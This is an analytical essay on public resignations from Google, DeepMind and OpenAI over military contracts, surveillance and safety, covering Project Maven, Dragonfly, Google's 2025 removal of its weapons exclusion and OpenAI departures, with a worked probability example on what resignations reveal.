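# Public resignations from AI companies over ethics and military use, and what they mean for AI governance

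## What a published resignation can show

Since 2018, employees of Google, OpenAI and other artificial intelligence (AI) companies have resigned and explained why in public posts, letters, essays or interviews. In these published resignations, they have objected to military contracts, surveillance, neglected safety work, advertising and the speed of development. Most of them worked for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies decide largely in private who may use their models, for what purposes and under what conditions, and a former employee's account is sometimes the only one outsiders get from someone who was there.

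On Saturday 7 March 2026, Caitlin Kalinowski announced that she had left OpenAI, where she had led hardware and robotics operations teams since November 2024 (Oreskovic, 2026). She objected to the company's agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks, government computer networks for secret work that usually have no connection to the public internet or to the supplier's own monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* quoted her as writing that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons. A red line is a use that a company or person rules out in advance, whatever the benefit, and a lethal autonomous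 weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. OpenAI's reply did not directly address her complaint about deliberation. An outsider who has seen neither the contract nor the meetings before it has only these two statements and the fact that a senior employee left. How much does that outsider learn from them about the way OpenAI makes such decisions?

### The limits companies set themselves

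Most of these resignations concern self-regulation, meaning the limits a company sets and enforces on itself. Some of these limits are much more binding than others, and a departing employee's complaint is hard to understand without knowing which limit they think failed.

Published principles are the loosest constraint. Google's include human oversight and alignment with international law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Outsiders cannot easily enforce them, and the company can rewrite them. A usage policy is more specific because it lists what customers may not do with a model. The company can cut off a customer who breaks the policy, but only if it notices the violation. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in October 2026, told the BBC that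 Google seemed to have limited visibility into how the Pentagon was deploying the company's AI, as IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reported. On a classified network, the company may have to rely on the customer's word that it is following the policy.

Contract terms are different because the customer has to agree to them and a court can in principle enforce them. This applies only to binding terms, which create an enforceable duty, and not to statements of intention. According to The Free Press Journal's *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience*, Google's agreement with the Pentagon includes language that the AI system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Read alone, that language looks like a prohibition, but the agreement also provides that Google has no right to control or veto lawful government operational decisions,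 which gives reason to doubt that it is one. The same agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", a version of the "any lawful use" terms that let a government use a model for any purpose it considers legal. What a supplier can do about a use it dislikes depends on the wording, which varies between contracts.

An internal review body may check a deal before a company signs it. Google says it reviews public-sector contracts for compliance with its policies and its AI principles, but outsiders can't tell from that general assurance whether the reviewers can stop a deal or only comment on it. A developer may also have a safety framework, a document in which it names dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons, sets thresholds for them, and commits to safeguards before it releases a model that crosses one. Such a framework covers what a model can do but may not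 address who the customer is, so a company can follow it fully and still sign a contract that leads staff to resign.

### Leaving, objecting, and doing both

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) provides the usual terms for how discontented members of an organisation respond. People who find that a firm, party or state is getting worse can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* defines loyalty as a willingness to stick with a group despite having criticisms of it. For Hirschman, loyalty mattered mostly because it keeps people in place long enough to complain.

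Exit can strengthen voice or weaken it. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint some force, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first and stop pressing for improvement. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly for years while competing with trucks. The shippers most likely to complain had already switched to trucks, and public money cushioned the losses, so managers felt little pressure from either former or remaining customers.

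Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over the Pentagon agreement, wrote that people who leave a top AI laboratory often go straight to another and usually collect a large bonus. If so, many of them give up little by leaving, and a company may lose its most persistent internal critics without having to answer them. Marginal Revolution's *Should You Resign?* (2026) raised the same worry about American prosecutors who had resigned over political pressure, arguing that "every principled resignation is an adverse selection" because the good people leave, the bad ones stay, and the institution gets worse.

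*Quitting in Protest*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, presents a formal model of the US civil service. In the model, a president who imposes policy from the centre demotivates officials who care about policy, and some of them quit rather than implicate themselves. Moderates are the most likely to quit, while more extreme officials may wait the president out in the hope of shaping policy later. Nobody has shown that AI companies work this way, and a chief executive has no fixed term to wait out. The model is still a reason not to take calm after a wave of departures as a sign that things have improved, since the people willing to resign may already have left.

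*Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a commentary on Hirschman's work, notes that exit may be an ambiguous signal, since a departure carries no precise message about what went wrong, whereas voice is "rich in information". In a published resignation, the departure is exit and the letter is voice, addressed to the public when the writer believes colleagues and managers have stopped listening. Hirschman recalled in a later essay, which shares the title of his book *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, that he had at first treated exit as generally costless, except where loyalty is present, and voice as costly. That account needs changing for an employee who gives up shares and a salary in order to speak.

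Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied officials who resigned in the United States and Britain during the twentieth century. In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), they argued that American officials should resign in protest more often and more loudly. They counted as a protest resigner anyone who criticised the government in terms "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro's *Book Review* (1976), which is mostly hostile, reports their figures. Only 8.7% of American resigners had protested, against 53.8% of British ones. Time's friendlier review, also titled *Resignation in Protest*, compared the departing Americans to guests too polite to say that a party was bad. Only 3% of the American protesters ever regained a position as good as the one they had left, compared with 20% of the Americans who left quietly. In Britain,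 protesters did slightly better than those who left quietly, at 45.2% to 41.7%. Weisband and Franck attributed this to British ministers keeping their seats in Parliament when they resign, which gives them a platform and an independent base.

An AI researcher is perhaps closer to the British minister than to the American official, because rival companies are keen to hire researchers who leave. That should make resignations in protest more common and each one slightly less informative.

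Weisband and Franck went further and argued that a protest resignation benefits the political system even when the resigner is wrong about the policy, because it brings a hidden issue into public debate. Shapiro was doubtful because a person who has gone public "is seeking to justify as well as to explain" and may select and slant accordingly. His best example was Elliot Richardson, the attorney general who resigned in 1973 rather than dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Few people knew that Richardson had spent the preceding weeks helping the White House restrain Cox, or that he had encouraged a colleague, Robert Bork, to carry out the order he refused. Shapiro seems right about the limits of such accounts as evidence. This doesn't refute Weisband and Franck's argument, since a slanted account can still start a debate that ought to happen, but anyone who wants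 to know what took place inside the institution has to examine the statement's claims individually.

### Four kinds of claim

Some sentences in a resignation letter report what the writer saw or heard. Turner wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign with the Pentagon, and that he had sent Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight, which then sat with policy staff until Google signed. Dated emails, minutes or colleagues' recollections would confirm his account, while a substantive reply to the proposal from before the signing would refute part of it. Kalinowski made the same kind of claim when she said OpenAI had announced its deal "without the guardrails defined", a phrase that The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal* carried from a Reuters report. Drafts of the agreement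 from before and after the announcement would largely settle it. Outsiders seldom get such papers, though a court or a legislature can sometimes demand them. Until then, readers can compare the company's reply with the complaint. Kalinowski had objected to how OpenAI arrived at the agreement, but the company's reply, at least as NPR quoted it, concerned what the agreement forbids.

A disagreement about policy is harder to test. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reported that Kirsch told the BBC Google's governance and oversight were "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings. Two people could read the same documents and still disagree about what is sufficient. But they could check the factual premise behind Kirsch's judgment, which was that Google seems to have no veto and little visibility into how the Pentagon uses its models. The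 text of the contract and a description of the monitoring arrangements would show whether that premise is true. If it is false, much of the disagreement would disappear.

Some people who resign also make forecasts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in the same month as Kirsch, wrote to colleagues that she no longer believed the technology would have a net positive impact on society. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that current AI is built on, left Google in 2023 and said it was hard to see how to stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. A forecast can be tested only with time, and only if the forecaster has named an outcome and a date, which people writing resignation letters rarely do. An employee may know what an unreleased model can do, but has no special knowledge of how armies or labour markets will respond to it. Inside knowledge is more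 useful for short-range predictions about the employer. Turner says he warned managers who were sure that Google would not sign, and within months it signed. His forecast had a definite outcome, but the public learned of it from him, after the fact.

The last kind is a statement of personal conscience. Liguori told the BBC that Google's push for AI in military operations made her "ashamed to work at Google". Turner wrote that he could not stay "in good conscience". The relevant evidence is the speaker's own conduct: whether they objected before leaving, what they gave up, and whether they then took up similar work elsewhere. Even if all of this supports the statement, it shows only that Liguori or Turner was sincere, and a sincere person can still have misread the contract.

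A single sentence often makes more than one of these kinds of claim. Kalinowski wrote that certain lines "deserved more deliberation than they got". How much deliberation they got is a matter of fact, to which she was a witness of some sort, but how much they deserved is a judgement. A reader may accept one claim and reject the other.

### Cost, and the people who say nothing

The main reason to give a resignation letter more weight than an anonymous complaint is that resigning may require a personal sacrifice. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, studied a version of this idea for protests and petitions. In their model, a policy maker tries to learn from turnout what citizens know, and activists add noise to that turnout. They found that the policy maker can learn more when taking part requires some sacrifice, because this lends credibility to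 those who turn up, even though it may keep some informed people at home.

Staff who resign from AI companies mainly risk losing pay and their next job. Much of their pay comes as company shares that vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years, so a person who leaves early forfeits any unvested shares. Turner stated that he had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed. That makes it hard to attribute his departure to a better offer, but it does not show that he understood Google's contract correctly. Such a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, so it mainly supports claims of conscience. It supports testimony a little, by making invention less likely, and hardly supports forecasts at all. Outsiders also tend to guess at the size of the sacrifice, because resignation letters do not usually include details of the writer's finances. A long-serving employee whose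 shares vested years ago may give up much less than a recent recruit.

The public record leaves out people who resign on principle and keep quiet. Shapiro's example was Thomas Jefferson, who left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without public criticism, although he had privately encouraged James Madison to attack the administration's policy in print. Under the Weisband and Franck test, he would have counted as a quiet leaver. Others have signed contracts that restrict what they can say. OpenAI for a time pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former employees to criticise the company, and ordinary confidentiality duties are close to universal. Liguori spoke to the BBC despite contractual restrictions, according to IBTimes UK, and said that colleagues feared retaliation. Google answered that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and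 strict rules against retaliation. The law protects whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation, but it covers only some disclosures. Someone who objects to a legal contract may have disclosed nothing that the law protects.

Motives are also mixed. Weisband and Franck praised Harold Ickes for leaving Harry Truman's cabinet on moral grounds, and thought he was too old to gain anything by it. Truman said Ickes had an inflated idea of his own importance and wanted to be president "in the worst way". Shapiro allowed that Truman may have been serving himself too. Outsiders can't settle a person's motives, but motives matter less than people suppose when documents could check the person's claim.

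Newspapers are also selective, since they are more likely to report that a senior person quit in protest than that a junior one left for personal reasons. Reporters also tend to overstate the person's role and make the motive seem clearer than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) first called Kalinowski OpenAI's "hardware and robotics chief", then added a company statement that she had handled hardware and operations within a robotics division that someone else led. VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer in artificial intelligence, resigns from Google* reported that Hinton left over ethical fears. He did have such fears about AI in general, but he said that Google "has acted very responsibly".

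### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether a company's review process can block a deal, and starts with even odds. After a contested deal, each employee independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of resigning publicly if the process can block deals, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it cannot. All these figures are invented. The outsider then sees that at least one employee has publicly resigned.

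If each of *n* employees has a chance *p* of resigning, the chance of at least one resignation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a company of 200, that chance is 9.5% if the process can block a deal and 18.1% if it cannot. Because the two possibilities start out equally likely, a resignation raises the probability that the process cannot block a deal from 50% to 18.1 ÷ (9.5 + 18.1), or about 66%.

| Employees | Chance of at least one resignation if review can block a deal | Chance if it cannot | Probability that it cannot, once someone resigns |
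|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 66% |
| 6,000 | 95.0% | 99.8% | 51% |

At the larger company the news is almost worthless. Among 6,000 people somebody was nearly certain to resign whether the process worked or not.

An outsider who can count the public resignations learns more than one who knows only that there was at least one. With these rates, the outsider should expect about three at the large company if review works and six if it does not. Exactly six would raise the probability that review does not work to about 76%. Exactly one would lower it to about 9%, so a single public resignation at a big company is, on these assumptions, mildly reassuring. Legal threats also change the estimate, because a public resignation is stronger evidence when few people dare to make one. If fear of lawyers made public resignations ten times rarer, whether or not review works, then seeing at least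 one at the company of 6,000 would put the probability that review does not work at about 64% instead of 51%.

In real cases, resignations are not independent, because colleagues talk and one letter prompts another. Nobody knows the true rates, and the count is unreliable because some people leave without publicly saying why.

Now suppose the writer reports in the letter that they were in the room when the reviewers refused the deal and an executive signed it anyway. Suppose also that such a letter is ten times as likely to appear if the process cannot block deals as if it can. Even odds that the process cannot block deals then become ten to one, or about 91%. The factor of ten is invented, like the other numbers, but the size of the workforce now has little effect on the result, because only the few people in that room could have written the letter, and the others who were there can contradict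 it.

An outsider can usually learn more from the content of a resignation statement than from the departure itself. At a company as large as OpenAI, one senior person's resignation over a Pentagon contract should change a careful observer's view very little. Kalinowski's claim that the announcement came before the guardrails should change it much more, because someone with the drafts could disprove the claim if it were false.

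## Google's weapons ban, 2014 to 2025

In June 2018, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It wrote that rule after thousands of employees signed a letter protesting its work on a Pentagon drone programme and about a dozen resigned over it. Google removed the rule in February 2025. DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014, had an older promise on the same subject, which its founders describe as a condition of the sale.

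### The condition of the 2014 sale

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, according to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google* in the magazine 1843. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*).

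The agreement is not public, so outsiders depend on the founders' accounts, which have at least been consistent. Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet* reported that, in the early years after the sale, Hassabis assured an audience he would not allow military applications of DeepMind's technology, so he did not invent the commitment in hindsight. When an interviewer said in 2025 that Hassabis had signed a contract ruling out military use, he did not dispute it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell who could enforce the condition, how long it lasted, or whether it covered technology that DeepMind built with other Google teams.

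The sale also required Google to set up an internal ethics committee. Hassabis said its members' names would come out "at some point". The Guardian asked about it repeatedly over the following years and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board had convened and its discussions were confidential. An unnamed person familiar with the deal told Hodson about a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control over DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Another source said all three of DeepMind's founders sat on the board. If this account is right, the board had legal power over a technology that did not exist yet, but we learn little from it about whether anyone could stop Google from selling an ordinary image classifier to an army.

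### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more footage than analysts could watch. It wanted an ordinary image classifier that would speed up the work by labeling objects and people automatically. Google was one of the suppliers, and many of its employees first heard of this in late February 2018, when word spread inside the company.

By April they were circulating a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project immediately and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. HotHardware's *Google Workers Resign Over Project Maven AI Designed For US Defense Department* reported over 3,100 signatures in April. By 16 May there were more than 4,000, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen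 Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed about 85,000 people that spring, so roughly one in twenty had signed.

The resignations became public in mid-May, when Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported that about a dozen people were leaving. It called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Three weeks later, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) put the number at "dozens". Gizmodo's figure is safer because its reporter had spoken to several of the people leaving.

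Their reasons went beyond drones. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do such potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others felt that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen to dissent. Several mentioned Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its arguments over diversity. One could no longer recommend the company to anyone and so saw no reason to stay. The most specific complaint was that managers had promised an update on an ethics policy within a few weeks, but staff had still not seen one by mid-May. One employee said the ethical questions "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". Caitlin Kalinowski made a similar criticism of OpenAI eight years later.

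Most of these people never attached their names to their reasons. They wrote accounts for an internal document, whose contents Gizmodo reported from sources. Laura Nolan, a software engineer in Ireland, was an exception. She left in 2018 and told the Guardian why the following year. She said she had not worked on the image recognition itself but had come to see her work as part of a chain that would end with the US military killing more people. She then joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and warned that autonomous weapons could commit atrocities by accident. She explained why she felt responsible for the drones despite working several steps removed from them, but said little about how Google had decided to take the contract.

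In its defence, Google said the software flagged images for human review and was intended to save lives. A spokesperson told The Register that the company was supplying open-source tools for recognising objects in unclassified data (*Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign*). Gizmodo pointed out that this complicated the protesters' case, because the Pentagon could have kept using freely available software without Google's help. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract to staff and took part in sessions where speakers argued for and against it.

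Academics answered part of this defence in an open letter from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an organisation of researchers worried about autonomous weapons. The letter had almost 300 signatures when The Register reported it. The signatories accepted that human analysts still reviewed Maven's output, but expected that commanders, once they trusted the software, would be tempted to reduce or drop this review, and that Maven would then become a basis for automated targeting. They also feared that Google might share its personal data on people all over the world with one country's military. I think most readers will find the first argument better, because it gives a reason to object even if Google's description of the product is correct.

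### What Google conceded, and why

On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. Google published its AI principles on 7 June, days after confirming the decision, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported. In October Google withdrew from bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that parts of the contract lay outside its government certifications.

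It is hard to credit the dozen resignations with much of this. In mid-May, Gizmodo judged that the mounting pressure had done little to sway the company. Google gave way less than three weeks later, but by then the academics had published their letter, and newspapers had printed internal emails in which Google executives worried about how the contract would look. According to press accounts of the June meeting, Greene told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The resignations were part of that backlash, but a letter with 4,000 signatures was presumably a larger part. Google had also said when Maven became known that it was drafting "policies and safeguards", so some kind of policy was probably already on the way, though perhaps a weaker one.

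The concession also cost Google little revenue. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, less than a hundredth of one per cent of Alphabet's 2017 revenue. Internal emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been under a quarter of one per cent. JEDI was much bigger, and Gizmodo had counted Google among the leading contenders in May. But Google lacked certification for part of the work and may not have expected to win, so its withdrawal is weak evidence that the principles cost it any revenue.

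The people who resigned gave up more than they had by signing, so their departures showed how strongly some of the signatories felt. Managers who saw a dozen people leave could reasonably wonder how many more would follow if the contract were renewed. But during his own campaign inside Google in 2026, Turner came to think that the company would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. He argues in his longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), that only a few people who are very hard to replace have that sort of leverage. If he is right, and the same was true in 2018, the dozen mostly anonymous departures mattered chiefly because they kept Maven in the news while management was deciding what to do.

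Staff also got less than they had asked for. They wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it let the contract run to its end. They had also asked for a promise never to build warfare technology, and the policy Google adopted was narrower than that.

### What the 2018 principles forbade

Google announced seven objectives for its AI work, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people, and four kinds of application it would not pursue. The first was technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google would still proceed despite a "material risk" of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The second was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. The third was surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and the fourth was any technology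 whose purpose conflicted with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

It is unclear from the wording whether this list would have stopped Maven. By Google's description, the software sorted images for a human reviewer and was meant to save lives, so injury was not its principal purpose. A critic could reply that finding people in drone footage directly facilitates injury when the drones are armed. Google set up no outside body to settle the question. Kelleher's headline called the pledge vague, which seems fair of the surveillance clause in particular, since Google did not say whose norms counted or who would decide that a system violated them. Google did specify that it would keep working with the military in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

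Google described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In the same announcement, it promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Employees who had just won a weapons ban probably paid more attention to the first statement, but the commitment they had won included both.

### Dragonfly

Google's commitment to the clause on human rights came into question within two months. On 1 August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a Google project to build a search engine for China that would censor results to suit the government. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more say over the ethics of what they were building.

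Jack Poulson, a research scientist who worked on search, resigned at the end of that month. He argued that Dragonfly broke the promise Google had made in June, and told The Intercept that he was one of about five people to leave over it. Unlike most of those who left over Maven, he gave details that others could check. In a letter to a US Senate committee, he described a censorship blacklist, a prototype that would let a Chinese partner company look up a user's searches by phone number, and a serious failure in Google's internal privacy review. Google answered that the work was exploratory and that it was not close to launching a search product in China. In July 2019, a Google executive told another Senate committee that the company had terminated the project.

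As with Maven, the resignations came with a staff letter and a series of leaks, so nobody can isolate their effect. Poulson's testimony still bears more directly on self-regulation than most of what the employees who resigned over Maven said. A team at Google kept building a censored search engine after the company published a principle that arguably forbade it, and if his account of the privacy review is accurate, the internal check that should have caught the problem failed. Legislators could question Google's executives under oath about that claim.

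### A pledge, and a failed attempt at independence

In the summer of 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, collected signatures for a pledge not to help anyone build, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, signed as individuals.

The pledge differed from Google's principles in two ways that became important later. It was much narrower, since it did not cover missiles that a person aims and fires. And Google could not revise the promise for people who had signed it as individuals. Nothing enforced the pledge except the signatories' reputations.

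DeepMind's founders, meanwhile, wanted a stronger safeguard than reputation. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind back out of Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's account of Hassabis. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the laboratory go. The founders thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, so one idea was to use a legal structure like those of non-profit groups.

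In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that DeepMind's talks to win autonomy from its parent had ended in failure, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) carried these details from the Wall Street Journal. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored various structures over the years and had both "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

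An earlier episode had already shown that a promise gave little protection once Google wanted to reorganise. Suleyman ran DeepMind's health division, which handled British hospital records, and he wrote in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also appointed an independent panel to oversee the division. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed and said that members' freedom to speak openly made for "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division anyway, and the partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and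 that the change did not allow Google to use patient data in its other products.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the latest step to keep Google from falling behind in the AI race. The merger made the scope of the 2014 condition unclear. "Technology coming out of DeepMind" had once meant the output of a separate laboratory in London. After the merger, the phrase could cover nearly all of Google's most advanced AI, or nothing if the condition had lapsed in the reorganisation. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that by 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. When Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised,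 he answered, "No, I don't think so", and pointed to a more dangerous world.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves in order to speak

Less than two weeks after Google announced the merger, the public learned that Geoffrey Hinton had resigned. He was 75 and had worked at Google for a decade. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google. He was not protesting anything the company had done.

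Hinton's departure is quite good evidence about why employees who stay keep silent, though it is poor evidence about Google's decisions. He was famous, near retirement and about as secure as an employee can be, yet he still felt that his job limited what he could say. Less secure colleagues presumably feel more limited, so their silence is little sign of approval. After leaving, Hinton criticised Google itself in 2025 for "reversing its stance on military AI applications", a remark that Turner quotes in his longer essay.

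### The 2025 revision

Google dropped all four exclusions on 4 February 2025. They had still been on its website on 30 January, according to an archived copy cited by Tiku and De Vynck (2025) in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Google announced the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post begins with an annual progress report, moves on to an updated safety framework, and only then explains that the company is refocusing its principles on "three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The words "weapons" and "surveillance" do not appear in it. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) noted in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that when Bloomberg's reporters asked for comment, a spokesperson sent them a link to the post.

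The Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quoted the central sentence of the new principles. Comparing that sentence and the blog post with the 2018 text shows what Google removed and what it kept.

| Subject | 2018 principles | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people | No specific exclusion |
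| Surveillance | None "violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific exclusion |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles |
| Other risks of harm | Proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, for all work |

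Hassabis told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replied that Hassabis could not announce changes and also say that there were none. Hassabis is partly right, because Google did have that test in 2018, but it applied only to risks that the other exclusions didn't cover. Weapons were excluded however large their benefits might be. In 2025 Google made the test its general rule, so managers could approve a weapons project if they judged the benefits large enough. This is a change of principle in the ordinary sense, even if the managers' own values stayed the same.

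Google gave several reasons. It said that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology used by billions, and that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could follow. It also pointed to the global competition for leadership in AI, and said it believed that democracies should lead AI development and work with companies to support national security. Hassabis added in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that capable models were now available from many suppliers, and that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited", such as defending against cyber and biological attacks. He told Perrigo that working with governments also opened the way to regulated industries such as banking and health care.

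Some of these reasons justify the change better than others. If an army can download a comparable model for free, Google's refusal to sell one achieves less. This is the old argument about Maven's open-source software, and it applies to general-purpose tools but doesn't justify custom work for a weapons programme. The appeal to cyber and biological defence is weaker still. Google had expressly allowed cybersecurity work for the military in 2018, and the weapons exclusion never covered defending people against a biological attack, so the company could do both without deleting it. The geopolitical argument could justify the deletion if one thinks that democracies need AI weapons and that Google should help build them. But Google never made that case openly. Its post refers to national security in general terms and doesn't specify what the company had become willing to do.

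The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, called the revision a broken promise. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC recalled that Google had made its commitments in response to the outcry over Maven, and objected that their replacements were vague. In an internal Google channel, Turner pointed out the discrepancy between Hassabis's statements, and many colleagues said they were disappointed. In 2018 staff had been able to fight over a contract that was coming up for renewal, but this time management had already published its decision when they complained. A year later Google (2026) still described the revision as an update to reflect its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

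Turner also argues that the revision appears to violate the 2018 weapons pledge. The revision alone doesn't establish that, since a company can drop a general ban on weapons and still refuse to help with autonomous ones. Hassabis told Axios that he remained opposed to lethal autonomous weapons, but added that some countries were building them. He also said that Google had "the right committees" and the right senior people to think through such trade-offs. From February 2025, the public had to rely on those people's judgement, with no published exclusion to back it up when Google negotiated its classified agreement with the Pentagon the following year.

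## Safety resignations at OpenAI, 2020 to 2025

Most of the employees who left OpenAI on principle between 2020 and 2025 objected to how the company handled the risks of its own technology, whereas those who left Google over Maven objected mainly to who the customer was. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit with a legal duty to benefit humanity, and some early programmers took large pay cuts to work there, so its staff could hold it to unusually explicit promises. For years the public heard little from people who thought OpenAI had broken those promises, partly because the company had been pressing departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatening their shares if they refused. This practice became public in May 2024.

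### An exit that created a competitor

Dario Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals, and said little in public at the time about why they had left.

A much fuller account came out in April 2026 in a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. The article draws partly on Amodei's notes. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge-and-assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. While OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Sam Altman, the chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands with that clause at the top, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that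 let Microsoft block any merger. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei had to read it aloud and get a colleague to confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

In a November 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman, however, Amodei said it was false that he had left over the Microsoft deal, and that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own. Both accounts can be true, since a contract dispute may have made Amodei distrust Altman without being the reason he left. But Amodei now runs a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about either version. The Microsoft contract would show whether the provision was there, but not what Altman said about it.

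Amodei's first demand had been to protect a clause meant to prevent a race between AGI developers, but by leaving to found Anthropic he added another developer to that race. His departure also gave later dissenters at OpenAI somewhere to go, and left the company without people whose objections its managers had reason to fear.

The New Yorker reported that in OpenAI's early years, executives discussed a plan to make governments compete to fund the company, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, said Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the danger of a war between great powers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he was not serious about the plan. If Hedley is right, a threat of resignation changed a major decision without the public knowing.

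### Saunders and Kokotajlo

William Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024. He had worked on Superalignment, a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He announced his departure on the forum LessWrong, where he described some of his work but gave no reason for leaving. When someone asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment".

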